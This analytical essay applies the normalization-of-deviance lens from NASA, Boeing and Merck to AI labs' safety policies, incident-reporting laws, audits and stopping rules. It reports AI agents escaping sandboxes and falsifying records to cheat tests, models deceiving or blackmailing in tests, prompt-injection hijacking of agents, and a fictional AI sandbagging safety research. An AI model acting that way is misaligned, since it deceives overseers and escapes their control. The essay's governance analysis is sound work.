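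In the model, each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, so when μ is small, a weak team can win by cutting corners. Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has only made a disaster more likely, by ε. Teams stop adjusting when the two effects are equal, at

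*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

With five teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. With two teams and the same values of μ and *e*, the formula gives complete safety.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader has to watch the runner-up. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The leader can be careful only up to the point where these are equal:

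*s* = Δ ÷ *e*

If *e* is still 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8. A lead of 0.1 allows only 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

The next table gives the average chance of disaster for different numbers of teams, again with μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
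| 2 | 0 per cent | 56 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 3 | 33 per cent | 63 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 5 | 60 per cent | 72 per cent | 67 per cent |

Risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. AI developers' situation is probably closest to the last column, since they can test one another's released models.

Nobody knows the real values of μ and *e*, so the percentages are only illustrations. The race in the model ends with the first powerful AI, whereas real developers release one system after another and can learn from small accidents. In the model, every precaution also slows development, but OpenAI lost weeks of training after a break-in that better containment might have prevented.

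The teams also know exactly how much danger they are accepting, which makes them perfect amoral calculators. People at NASA and Boeing underestimated the danger, and a team that does the same in a race will take more risk than it means to.

The most useful result is that even a leader that sincerely wants to be careful can be only as careful as the size of its lead allows, unless it is willing to lose.

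### Drift without calculation

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms lead organisations gradually towards disaster without requiring anyone to make a calculated choice. These are production pressure, structural secrecy, false assurance from past success, and the erosion of independent oversight. False assurance means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Oversight erodes as regulators and companies come to work together more comfortably.

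In their account, each historical case mainly illustrates one or two of these mechanisms. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, operators had grown used to handling small faults with unreported workarounds before a stuck valve led to a partial meltdown in 1979. The labs, they argue, show all four mechanisms at once and are young companies without the decades of experience that Boeing had with the 737.

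False assurance is fairly easy to find. Willison, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger on companies that let AI agents take important actions based on unreliable output. An attacker can hijack such an agent with instructions hidden in text it reads. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies relax or skip human checks because "it worked last time". The space shuttle similarly flew 24 times before it lost a crew. By the end of the programme it had lost two crews in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5, according to *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft engineer. That rate is far closer to the engineers' estimate than to the managers'.

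Oversight of AI is also weak, since developers write, apply and enforce most of the safety policies meant to restrain them. But there was very little oversight to begin with, so it has hardly eroded.

The evidence on the burden of proof is thinner. Barkett and colleagues write that people who urge caution at the labs now have to overcome those who want speed, as they did at NASA. Of the four works they cite for this, three date from 2018 or earlier, before today's chatbots existed. One of those three is a later edition of the race model, which assumes competitive pressure and does not measure it. The claim may be true, but it needs evidence from inside the labs.

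### Do safety policies follow evidence or rivals?

Barkett and colleagues concede that signs consistent with normalization do not prove it, and they propose a partial test based on how labs revise their published safety policies. If a lab is learning, revisions should follow new safety information. If it is normalizing danger, revisions should follow competitive events, the rules should loosen, and clauses about competitors should become permanent.

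The best candidates are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. The table applies the test to their main revisions, based on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

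| Revision | Main changes | Reason given | What it seems to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Allows six months between full evaluations instead of three; adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Constant testing left too little time to improve the tests | Experience with testing |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | Experience with testing |
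| OpenAI, April 2025 | Allows looser requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The risks depend partly on what others release | Rivals |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Stops requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little risk | Its own next release |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause whatever rivals do; adds regular published risk reports | One careful company cannot make the whole industry safe | Rivals, politics and unclear tests |

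The last of these matters most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before a model reached the next level. The new policy promises a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes it still has a "significant lead". If all its leading competitors can make such a case, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation the race model predicts is most dangerous.

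Anthropic defends the change as an answer to a collective action problem. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed the rule in anticipation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

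Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement: governments had acted slowly, some of the future safeguards might be impossible for one company, and the tests had proved much less clear than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

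The collective action argument is partly reasonable, because in the race model a careful leader that drops out lets someone else win. But the argument works only if the company that carries on is safer than its rivals, and every developer can believe that about itself.

Outsiders disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think the company did break its commitments. The policy's wording supports the defence, but a promise that a company can withdraw when rivals get close does little to constrain it under competition.

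OpenAI attached four conditions to its clause about rivals. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The clause still drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). The update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Outsiders should be able to tell if OpenAI uses the clause, because it promised to announce any adjustment.

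In the same update, OpenAI listed two misalignment risks, deliberate underperformance and the undermining of safeguards, as research topics because they did not yet meet its criteria for formally tracked risks. One criterion requires a risk to be measurable. A hazard that is hard to measure can therefore miss the strictest review, much as MCAS did when Boeing rated its failure as only "major".

On this test, the two revisions that loosen the rules most for a close race respond more to rivals than to new evidence about danger. That gives Barkett and colleagues some support, but their test misses that a company can respond to rivals without normalizing anything. Anthropic still publishes the stronger safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, so its staff don't have to believe that going without them is safe. That is closer to a calculation made openly than to the sincere mistake Vaughan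 describes.

The May 2025 revision fits neither side of the test. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard the same month it first applied it to a model. NASA similarly waived its rule about backup seals a week before a flight. A rule change deserves suspicion when it comes just before the rule would constrain the organization that made it, whatever rivals are doing, though Anthropic's reasoning about insiders may be right.

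The changelog also shows that Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's evaluations in late March 2025, before it reached ASL-3 in May. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a forum post that compares Anthropic with NASA, is therefore wrong to accuse the company of breaking a promise to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3.

### If a developer caught its model escaping

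The ambiguity of the evidence so far may not be the only reason labs loosen their rules. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that even proof of danger might not change their minds. He imagined a developer that catches its AI trying to copy itself out of the data centre, then searches the logs and finds many earlier attempts that the AI had covered up. He thought this would be much clearer than any evidence a developer was likely to get.

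Even then, he argued, the people who would have to agree to stop might not be persuaded. They could reply that nobody knows why the model did it, that earlier warnings about AI had not come true, or that engineers could block this particular route. They would also point to competitors who would not stop.

The contrary view is that people ignore vague warnings but respond to clear ones. Anthropic based its first policy partly on this hope. It expected that if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. By 2026 Anthropic had concluded that this had mostly failed, because it was never certain enough that a model had crossed a threshold. This failure is disappointing, but it doesn't refute the contrary view, because the evidence was never clear.

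NASA provides better evidence. In January 1967 three astronauts died in a fire during a test of the first crewed Apollo spacecraft. Although NASA was racing the Soviet Union to the moon, it spent 20 months investigating and redesigning the spacecraft before it flew a crew. The Soviets also suspended crewed flights, from Vladimir Komarov's death in April 1967 until October 1968, although *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* contrasts NASA's pause with a Soviet programme that did not stop after its failures. So for most of NASA's pause, its rival was not pulling ahead. Nobody could explain away the three deaths, either. The case shows that a racing organisation can stop after deaths, which is easier than stopping after a worrying test.

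The events of 2026 resemble Shlegeris's story in some respects. OpenAI's agents escaped, and some falsified records, though they were trying to cheat on a test rather than to free themselves from human control. OpenAI continued the work while only its staff knew that agents had gone outside their limits. It paused some training after the July attack, then released a stronger model within two months of the attack.

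OpenAI also ended its September pause much as Shlegeris would have predicted. It resumed training once it had repaired the sandboxes, although the repairs do not show that a model has stopped trying to escape.

But he seems to have been too pessimistic about whether a developer would stop at all. The September pause followed an escape attempt that did far less damage than the July attack, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. After one public accident, weaker evidence was enough to make a developer stop. Nobody can know yet how long that caution will last, and at NASA, vigilance faded again after *Challenger*.

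*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from 2025, shows how such a decision might look with much higher stakes. A company named OpenBrain has put an AI, Agent-4, in charge of much of its research. The company's monitors notice that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been doing the work badly on purpose. Probes of its internal states also suggest that it is often processing ideas such as deception and takeover. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, and the probes are known to give false alarms.

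OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to an older model. The leadership is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. After a leak, the decision passes to a small committee of company managers and government officials. As a compromise, the chief executive proposes giving Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

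The story has two endings. Its writers first wrote the one in which the race continues, because it seemed most plausible to them. The compromise is believable because it resembles what Boeing and the FAA did after the first crash, but a scenario is not evidence, and this one sets up its dilemma deliberately.

### The case against the comparison

AI labs are arguably very different from the organisations in the four cases. Anthropic and OpenAI have published tests in which their own models blackmailed or deceived, whereas no tobacco company published experiments designed to show how its cigarettes might kill people. Barkett and colleagues accept that the AI safety field is far more aware of its risks than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage.

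The idea of deviance also fits AI poorly. A burnt O-ring was a clear departure from the shuttle's design, but no comparable specification exists for a language model, and its makers discover much of what it does by testing it. Barkett and colleagues admit that it is often unclear whether a strange result is an anomaly or normal behaviour. If so, a lab that gets used to strange results may just be learning how its product normally behaves.

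AI labs may also have been right to continue so far. By autumn 2026, no frontier lab had published evidence that misalignment had killed anyone. Developers can also switch off or replace a model within hours, whereas Merck could not take back pills patients had already swallowed. Continuing to work on a product that is useful, monitored and easy to withdraw is therefore different from what Merck did in 2003.

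Policy revisions may also correct earlier mistakes. Anthropic wrote its first safety policy in 2023, when models were mostly chatbots, and two and a half years of experience have very likely shown some of the rules to be wrong. A critic might add that if every loosened rule counts as a sign of decay, the theory can't be disproved.

These points are strong against the tobacco comparison and weaker against the others. Awareness of the danger did not prevent NASA's disaster, even though engineers had described the joint's failure in writing as potentially catastrophic. It also did not help on 27 June 2026, when staff at an unusually safety-conscious kind of company saw agents making suspicious connections and let the run continue. Models will also become harder to withdraw as customers and the labs' own research come to depend on them.

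The lack of a specification makes gradual acceptance harder to detect, but no less likely. Anyone at NASA could compare a burnt O-ring with the drawings, whereas a lab may only be able to compare a model with last year's.

### How likely each response is

Suppose a frontier lab finds serious evidence of misalignment in a model it wants to release, and a rival is a few months behind. The odds below are rough judgements of how likely each response is to play a substantial part, because there are too few cases to calculate them. They add up to more than 100 per cent because one lab can respond in several ways.

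| Response | What an outsider might see | Rough odds |
|---|---|---|
| Reframing | The lab announces an innocent explanation before anyone has tested it | 4 in 5 |
| Delay | The lab releases the model with extra monitoring and promises a fix later | 3 in 4 |
| Normalization of deviance | Reports compare each model only with the last one, and some kinds of incident stop appearing | 3 in 5, over several models |
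| Suppression by one lab, for months | A leak, or a sudden disclosure soon after a rival's | 2 in 5 |
| Concealment by the whole industry, for decades | Identical denials, and joint bodies that pay for doubt | Less than 1 in 20 |

Suppression on the tobacco companies' scale required unusual conditions: the product itself was the hazard, it had no foreseeable fix, and the companies had agreed not to expose one another. AI developers can hope to train misalignment away, so admitting to it would not necessarily end their business. Evidence could also get out through staff who move between competitors, or through the logs of organisations that an agent attacks. Several developers have told the public for years that advanced AI could be dangerous, which would make a blanket denial hard to believe.

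Hiding a particular finding for some months is much easier, because the lab may be the only organisation that can run the tests before a release. Lawsuits such as California's will also give lawyers a reason to control what staff write down. At the tobacco companies, such control by lawyers helped hide evidence of danger.

Competition can prolong silence even when companies haven't agreed to stay quiet. Carmakers tend to announce recalls in clusters, and the first company to announce suffers the largest fall in its share price. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own breaches within weeks of OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. The attack may simply have prompted both companies to search their records, but the public evidence would look the same if developers had been waiting for someone else to disclose first.

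Reframing the evidence is the most likely response because it requires few conditions. Merck had a result with two possible explanations, it was losing ground to a rival, and nobody had the power to make it test the convenient explanation first. AI labs meet all three conditions, and evidence of misalignment is more ambiguous than Merck's 20 heart attacks against 4. In four of the five sets of 2026 incidents compared in the previous section, the developer pointed to circumstances such as a faulty configuration, impossible tasks or a rare combination of events. Some of those explanations are probably correct, so the sign to watch for is a developer releasing a model before testing its explanation.

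That tally cannot show that suppression is rare, because it would not include a well-hidden incident. The case for expecting reframing and gradual acceptance rather than long concealment therefore depends mostly on conditions inside the industry, which support it fairly strongly.

Normalization takes longer. At NASA, it took repeated damage, flights that survived it, and a review process that could turn each surprise into an accepted risk. AI agents produce odd behaviour far more often than the shuttle flew, and most of it does no harm, so a lab could go through the same cycle in months. Anthropic may have provided an early example when, under time pressure, it used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. According to *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, Anthropic acknowledged in its own report that a misaligned model could influence its test this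 way, and called this "a risk we are actively monitoring". One disclosed exception is weak evidence of normalization, but the evidence would be stronger if Anthropic kept doing this and stopped mentioning it in later reports.

There is also good evidence against this, since in November OpenAI was still reporting odd behavior that had done no harm, such as the email-copying scripts.

Labs are likely to delay acting on a danger whenever a fix seems close, as one did at Boeing after the first crash. Software developers are used to shipping a product and fixing it afterwards, and a rival two months behind makes even a short pause hard to accept. Many such delays would do no harm, because the fix would arrive in days. But a lab that promises to train deception out of a model may have no reliable way to tell whether it has succeeded, whereas Boeing's engineers could see what was wrong with MCAS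 and check that the new version would not do it again.

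## What stopped these patterns before, and what AI has in its place

A lab's promise to train deception out of a model is worth little unless somebody outside the lab can check it. After each of the four cases, judges, lawmakers or the organisation itself created new checks of this kind. Later failures at NASA and Boeing show where some of these checks did not work.

### Opening the files

Lawsuits in the 1990s began the release of the tobacco papers, and Judge Kessler's 2006 order extended it. The release was a remedy for suppression, and anyone can still read the papers. But the files opened more than forty years after Teague's review, and releasing old papers doesn't make a company write down new concerns. The Brown & Williamson lawyer who wanted research files shipped abroad in 1985 also wanted nobody to make notes about it.

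The drug reforms were meant to make evidence public earlier. In September 2004, the month Merck withdrew Vioxx, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials whose sponsors had publicly registered them before enrolling the first patient. A company can't easily hide a registered trial or quietly change what the trial was supposed to measure.

In 2007 Congress required registration of most drug trials. Sponsors had to post their results, normally within a year of finishing, or risk fines of up to $10,000 a day. The same law let the FDA order a new safety label instead of negotiating over it. That process takes about 90 days, whereas doctors waited 14 months for the new Vioxx label.

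Trial sponsors complied less well with the duty to post results. In a 2020 paper in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues checked 4,209 trials and found that 41 per cent had posted results on time and 64 per cent had posted them at all. The FDA had not yet fined anyone for failing to post results.

AI developers have no such register for safety tests, so outsiders may never learn how often a lab reworded a test before it got a result it liked.

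### NASA's safety office and the loss of *Columbia*

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident called its chapter on NASA's safety staff "The Silent Safety Program" because no witness had mentioned the staff in many hours of testimony. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw the development of the shuttle's hardware. Nobody invited a safety engineer to the telephone conference the night before the launch.

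NASA had also weakened its reporting rules. In 1983, to streamline the system, it stopped requiring the booster managers to tell the programme's managers in Houston about most flight safety problems.

An earlier reform hadn't helped either. After the Apollo fire of 1967, Congress set up a safety panel to advise NASA. The panel began reviewing the shuttle in 1971, but the Commission found no sign that it had examined the design of the booster joint.

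In 1986 NASA created a safety office at headquarters whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. The office was supposed to interrupt the normalization of deviance by giving a say over anomalies to people who had no launch schedule to meet.

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* and hit its left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights with usable pictures, although the shuttle's specifications allowed no debris to strike it. Managers had come to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem. After a large piece came off in October 2002, they ordered an analysis but let two more shuttles launch before it was due, the second of which was *Columbia*.

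While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The board noted that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had to in 1986.

The safety office still existed in 2003, but it had lost much of its ability to say no. It had little authority over the safety staff at NASA's centres, who relied on funding from the programmes they were checking. NASA had also cut the shuttle's budget by about 40 per cent in real terms over the previous decade.

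NASA then set up an engineering and safety centre with its own budget. When a large piece of foam came off again in July 2005, on the first flight after *Columbia*, NASA stopped flying for a year. It lost no more crews before the shuttle retired in 2011. That is encouraging but weak evidence that the second reform worked, because even at the programme's overall loss rate of 1 in 67.5, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was

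(1 − 1/67.5)²² ≈ 0.72

### The aircraft law and the missing bolts

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act to counter the reframing and structural secrecy that had allowed MCAS through FAA certification. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the controls without the pilot's input. The FAA approves the company employees who carry out checks on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with their work.

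An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made it harder, but not impossible, for managers to retaliate against these employees.

The next failure had a different cause. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 16,000 feet. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at the Renton factory had opened the panel so that others could repair rivets, and that it had been put back without its four bolts. No one had recorded the removal. The board blamed Boeing's training and supervision of factory workers, and said the FAA had not dealt effectively with repeated lapses of the same kind.

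The factory had lost many experienced workers during the pandemic, and its staff had become less disciplined about recording every part they removed from a plane. The 2020 Act mainly covered how the FAA approves designs, and this design was sound as long as workers installed the bolts. Ed Pierson had warned Boeing in 2018 about work at the same factory.

### What AI developers must report

The closest AI equivalents to these reforms are rules that require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. California's SB 53 was the first American law of this kind. It has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement the law. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits.

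| Law | In force in December 2026? | Deadline for reporting an incident | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice, depending on the harm | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

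California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations. California's maximum penalty is about what OpenAI was spending every two days to search its own logs, while a company with $20 billion in turnover could owe the EU $600 million for a violation.

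SB 53 failed its first big test. At a hearing on 10 August 2026 a state official said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), explains why. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this causes death or injury;
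- a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, results in harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody died at Hugging Face, so only the last of these could have applied. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. A regulator could have argued that the exclusion did not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not the falsified records that METR found. But the regulator would still have had to link the deception to a catastrophe on that scale.

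Even when an incident is reported, the public may not learn about it. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027. The tobacco archive, by contrast, made companies' internal documents public, though there are good reasons not to publish details that would help someone exploit a security flaw.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests how much the public may not know. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 of them (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The attorney general sued under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. OpenAI replied that every major lab faces the same problem and that it had been transparent (Associated Press, 2026).

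SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, which gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. American aviation reduces this problem for near misses by giving pilots some protection from penalties if they promptly report an unintentional violation. Another solution is to require developers to look. OpenAI itself asked California in August to require monitoring during training and testing, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

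In November, an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline. These proposals are not law. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office.

### A bad result with no incident

Suppose that a lab's own test suggests that an unreleased model deceives its developers, and nothing has gone wrong outside the lab.

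Under SB 53, the result would probably not count as an incident. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are the best chance under the law of catching such evidence early, but the developer writes them. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, but not if it shelves the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

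The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses them if they were reasonable at the time and the developer made them in good faith. This exception protects honest mistakes, and it might also have protected Merck's first statement about naproxen, which had some science behind it. It is therefore hard to punish a developer for reframing an ambiguous result until somebody has tested the harmless explanation.

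Employees may be the better route. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff responsible for addressing critical safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls it a major success that employees can report many more safety problems under the law. But the strongest protection covers only a small group, which may not include an engineer who sees something odd in a server log. Newsom's panel wants to include contractors and former employees.

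*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents to include near misses. If that definition were used more widely, many escapes from test environments would count as incidents. A worrying answer alone would still not count, because no one has agreed how worrying an answer must be to qualify.

Europe comes closest to covering such a result. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs must give the authorities a report on the risks of its most capable models before putting them on the market. It may continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, but it largely sets its own criteria for deciding this.

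### Who checks, and who pays them

An early draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly (2025). The final law requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. California has since passed laws to register AI auditors and set standards for them, and Newsom's panel would make independent testing compulsory.

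In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth. An audit today is therefore a much better defence against sincere error than against suppression.

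Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine governance records and interview staff. METR could not do this for the decisions OpenAI made in June and July. An evaluator working inside OpenAI might have learned of the agents' 27 June activity as it happened. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

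These promises raise the same questions as NASA's safety office: who pays the evaluators, whether they attend the meetings where managers decide, and what happens if they object. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Newsom's panel suggests that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. That would weaken the pressure, but many people in this small field will still hope to work for a lab one day.

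Independent audits can also become an end in themselves. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations come to perform risk management without asking whether it reduces any risk. They give audits that look only at the model as an example, because accidents often come from how people and systems interact. Testing a single model might not have revealed the risk of the July attack, in which hundreds of agents worked together.

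### Rules fixed in advance

A stopping rule can keep the burden of proof from shifting onto the people who want to stop. The organisation decides, before it has the evidence, which result will make it stop. If it gets that result, work stops, and whoever wants to resume has to justify resuming.

A rule's effect depends on whether its reference point is fixed. A rule that hot gas on any O-ring grounds the shuttle until engineers can explain and predict the damage would have stopped flights in November 1981, when gas burned 0.053 inch into a ring. A rule that stopped flights only for damage worse than any seen before would have let them continue after the 0.050-inch burn in February 1984, because its threshold shifts with whatever damage people have come to accept.

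For an AI model, a lab might decide to stop if it catches two or more covert actions in 1,000 test runs. If the model acts covertly in 0.4 per cent of runs, as o3 did after its training, the chance that it passes with none or one is

0.996¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1,000 × 0.004 × 0.996⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.09

The rule therefore catches such a model about nine times in ten. But if the lab can rerun the test ten times and keep the best result, the model's chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. A useful rule must also fix how many attempts count, as a register of trials does for drugs. Even such a rule can't do much about a model that recognises the test.

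A written safety case also puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required one for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the *Piper Alpha* disaster killed 167 people. If a lab had to produce one before training continued, inconclusive evidence would delay the training instead of the safety work. SB 53 does not require this.

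Safety cases can fail too. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people involved assumed that a plane with thirty years of service was safe anyway.

The people who set a rule can usually change it. Lawrence Mulloy waived his own launch constraint six times, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause before the pledge had stopped it. Legislators do this too. The 2020 aircraft law barred the FAA from approving new airliners without modern crew-alerting systems, starting two years later. When Boeing was about to miss the deadline with two versions of the MAX, Congress exempted them in return for some safety improvements. The exemption may have been sensible, since pilots would otherwise have had to switch between different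 cockpits, but Congress granted it when the rule was about to cost Boeing money.

Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own safety plan can be fined. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that this sets a low minimum: "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". His group has accused OpenAI of failing to meet even that, saying the company released GPT-6 Astra without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). No court has ruled on the claim.

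A developer can also change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule, and explain the change a few weeks later. A simple fix would be to apply loosened rules only to models whose testing has not yet begun. A lab could still correct a bad rule, but it couldn't loosen one to pass a model it had already started testing.

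Newsom's panel would take the final decision away from the company in an emergency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state could order a developer to halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The burden of proof would again fall on the side that wants to stop, in this case the state. But the order would take effect at once, and the developer would have to keep the model off while a court heard its challenge.
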